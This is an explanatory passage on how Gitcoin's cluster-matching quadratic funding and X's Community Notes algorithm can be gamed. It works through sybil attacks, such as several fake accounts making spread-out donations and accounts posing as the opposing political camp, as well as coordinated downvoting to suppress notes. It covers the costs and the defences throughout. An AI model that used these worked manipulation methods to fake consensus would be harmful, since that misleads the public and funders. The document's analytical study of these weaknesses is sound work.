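Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who managed funding rounds. All eight thought cluster matching distributed money better than the old formula, and one said projects now had less reason to "game the system". But half worried that cluster matching gave people less reason to take part, because a new donor no longer guaranteed a larger match.

Projects soon noticed the difference. In the discussion of Gitcoin's *GG23 OSS Program Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), one participant compared two projects:

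- ABI Ninja raised $79.68 from 41 donors and received a match of $5,298.
- SuperUI raised $250.45 from 79 donors and received a match of $356.

Another project had 168 donors, the fifth-highest number in its round, but came 22nd in matching money. Its team had brought in people who were new to Gitcoin, and asked whether it should rely on experienced donors instead. The organisers replied that donors who support only one project attract less matching money, and advised projects to ask their supporters to give to other projects too.

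The organisers of an earlier round found the same problem. According to Gitcoin's *GG21 OpenCivics Collaborative Research Retrospective*, cluster matching had penalised projects that mobilised their own supporters, so the organisers used an equal blend of the new and old formulas. A volunteer whom Miller and colleagues interviewed also complained that people's votes counted for less when they independently agreed on which projects were good.

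In a 2024 round, the change gave 58 of 75 projects more than they would have received under ordinary quadratic funding and gave 15 less, according to Giveth's *GIV-Earth Round Results & Wrap-up* (2024).

The advice to spread donations is just as useful to an attacker. Suppose one person controls four accounts that each give $25 to X. If each account also gives $1 to each of five projects that none of the other accounts supports, then under the formula that Miller and colleagues published, X's match before scaling rises from zero to $250, at a cost of $20. If the attacker also owns those 20 projects, they get the $20 back. Gitcoin has since added a method that uses indirect connections between donors and projects, which may make this attack less effective.

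A participant in the 2025 discussion made a similar allegation. They claimed to have traced payments from projects to verified accounts, which gave more than 99% of the money back and made a few tiny donations to other projects. Gitcoin said it was investigating, so the claim remains unproven. Separately, Gitcoin excluded two projects from matching for offering people rewards for donating.

### How Community Notes scores a correction

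On X, volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the algorithm that decides which notes the public sees. It predicts each rating as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

- μ is the average level of all ratings.
- i_u is the rater's intercept, which is high if the rater is generous.
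- i_n is the note's intercept, which is high if people with different views find the note helpful.
- f_u and f_n are the rater's and the note's factors, their positions on a scale that usually matches left and right in politics.

The algorithm estimates all these numbers together from past ratings, with a penalty on large values. A note usually needs an intercept above 0.40 to appear. If only one camp likes a note, the algorithm attributes most of the support to the match between the raters' factors and the note's, which leaves the intercept low.

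As a simplified example, suppose μ is 0.17, no rater is generous or harsh, and all the raters of a note have a factor of +0.5 and call it helpful. With the published penalties, the note's intercept is only about 0.35, however many raters there are. If half the raters instead have a factor of −0.5 and all still call the note helpful, the intercept is about 0.72.

But a few raters from the other side can raise the intercept substantially. If 20 raters at +0.5 and one at −0.5 call the note helpful, the intercept is about 0.53. X therefore requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, among other safeguards. An attacker who wants to publish a note needs accounts that appear to belong to the opposing camp.

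### Manufacturing agreement

Selvam and colleagues, who include four members of X's Community Notes team, tested whether someone could create such accounts. They used the public record of 127 million ratings and ran every attack offline. They first trained a model to predict a note's intercept and factor from its text. Then they simulated 100 accounts, each rating 100 existing notes as someone at a chosen political position would. The accounts' factors ended up spread between −0.4 and 0.4.

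Once the accounts are in place, they can all rate a target note as helpful. Selvam and colleagues calculated how many notes under two weeks old an attacker could push over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. The table shows their results for accounts in the range they achieved and in the wider range found among real users.

| Notes with an intercept below | Factors from −0.4 to 0.4 | Factors from −1 to 1 |
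|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The attack works best on notes that are already close to the threshold and can't push the worst ones over it. Ten ratings would cost about $30.50, almost all of it for phone plans at $3 a month, because X requires a verified phone number. The calculation covers only the core algorithm, without X's checks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together. It also ignores the extra ratings a note attracts once it becomes visible, which could lead the algorithm to hide it again.

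The same analysis found that a rating of "not helpful" can sometimes raise a note's intercept. If the raters' factors are held fixed, the algorithm in effect fits a straight line to the ratings plotted against those factors, and the intercept is the line's height at zero. Suppose raters at −0.5 all give a note 1, and one rater at −1 gives it 0. The line through these points rises steeply and reaches 2 at zero. The penalties lower the intercept, but the "not helpful" rating can still help the note.

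In response, X now also calculates a score from only the ratings it requested. If this score differs too much from the one based on all ratings, the note does not appear. An attacker can no longer just choose a target and send ten accounts to it. If X asked a random 1% of raters about each note, the attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost from about $30 to about $3,000.

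### Hiding notes without pretending

Suppressing a note is simpler, because a camp can block agreement by withholding its own support. Truong, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), using simulated ratings and X's public code. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. In one set of tests, dishonest raters voted against any helpful note whose factor was on the side they wanted to suppress, and rated everything else honestly.

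The damage began when about 5% of raters were dishonest. At about 20%, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes on the targeted side, while the other side's notes were almost unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or preferred notes from particular camps, as few as 5% of raters acting dishonestly could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. When dishonest raters attacked helpful notes from both sides, the system broke down at about 12%.

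The algorithm has a filter that removes raters if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the algorithm's final decisions. This worked while dishonest raters were rare. Once there were enough of them to change the decisions, their ratings matched the results and the filter no longer removed them.

These are percentages of all raters, and the attack targets one side's notes throughout the system. About 1.15 million people had rated notes by June 2025, so 5% would be more than 57,000 accounts. Even without an attack, the simulated algorithm failed to publish 30–40% of the helpful notes.

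Real suppression campaigns have been much smaller. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* reports that five accounts worked together during the 2024 British election, voting against 97% of the corrective notes on 84 posts from accounts linked to the Conservative Party. They also often wrote notes arguing that no correction was needed. An unusually high proportion of the notes they targeted disappeared from view. The five accounts may not have caused every removal, because some of their arguments were correct and other people were voting too. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts.

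Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* also found people using Telegram to organise votes against notes that were already visible. They were apparently real people coordinating openly, so a check for duplicate identities would not have stopped them.

Requiring more ratings makes Community Notes harder to attack but delays corrections. In Selvam and colleagues' data, 88% of notes were still waiting for enough agreement. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), X has tightened some of its thresholds, but since late 2025 it has also used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

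### Who can pretend to belong to another camp

Both systems infer people's positions from their behaviour, so participants can change their apparent position without lying on a form. On Gitcoin they can do this by giving money to other projects, and on X by rating notes as an opponent would, which takes only a few cents' worth of effort per note. A developer who groups annotators by their answers is open to the same kind of infiltration.

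Publishing the similarity measure makes this easier. X releases the code for the rating model its staff designed, and all the ratings after 48 hours, so an attacker could learn where an account stands. Selvam and colleagues used the same data to find the weakness and test a remedy. Gitcoin's formula and donations are also public, but projects in the 2025 round still asked for figures on how similar their donors were, because they couldn't work out why their matches were so low. A developer could keep the annotators' groups secret, but annotators and outside researchers would then find it harder to detect mistakes or favouritism.

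Paid annotation has one advantage over both systems: a developer can assign questions at random, whereas Gitcoin's donors choose their projects and most people on X can choose which notes to rate. Random assignment doesn't remove duplicate accounts, but someone with 5% of the accounts would supply about 5% of the answers to each question, instead of sending every account to the same one.
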